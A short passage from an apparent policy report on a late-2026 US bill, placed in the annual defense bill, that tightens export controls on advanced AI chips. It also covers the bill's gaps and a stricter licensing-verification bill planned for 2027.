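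By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the bill and that the Senate had put it in the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders have since approved it for the final version, and that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed has agreed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

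Even if it becomes law, the act would cover only part of what an agreement needs. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't cover the US fleet, which is the largest of any country, or any chips Huawei makes. It also provides no way to disable a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which every advanced chip would have to verify a license before going online.
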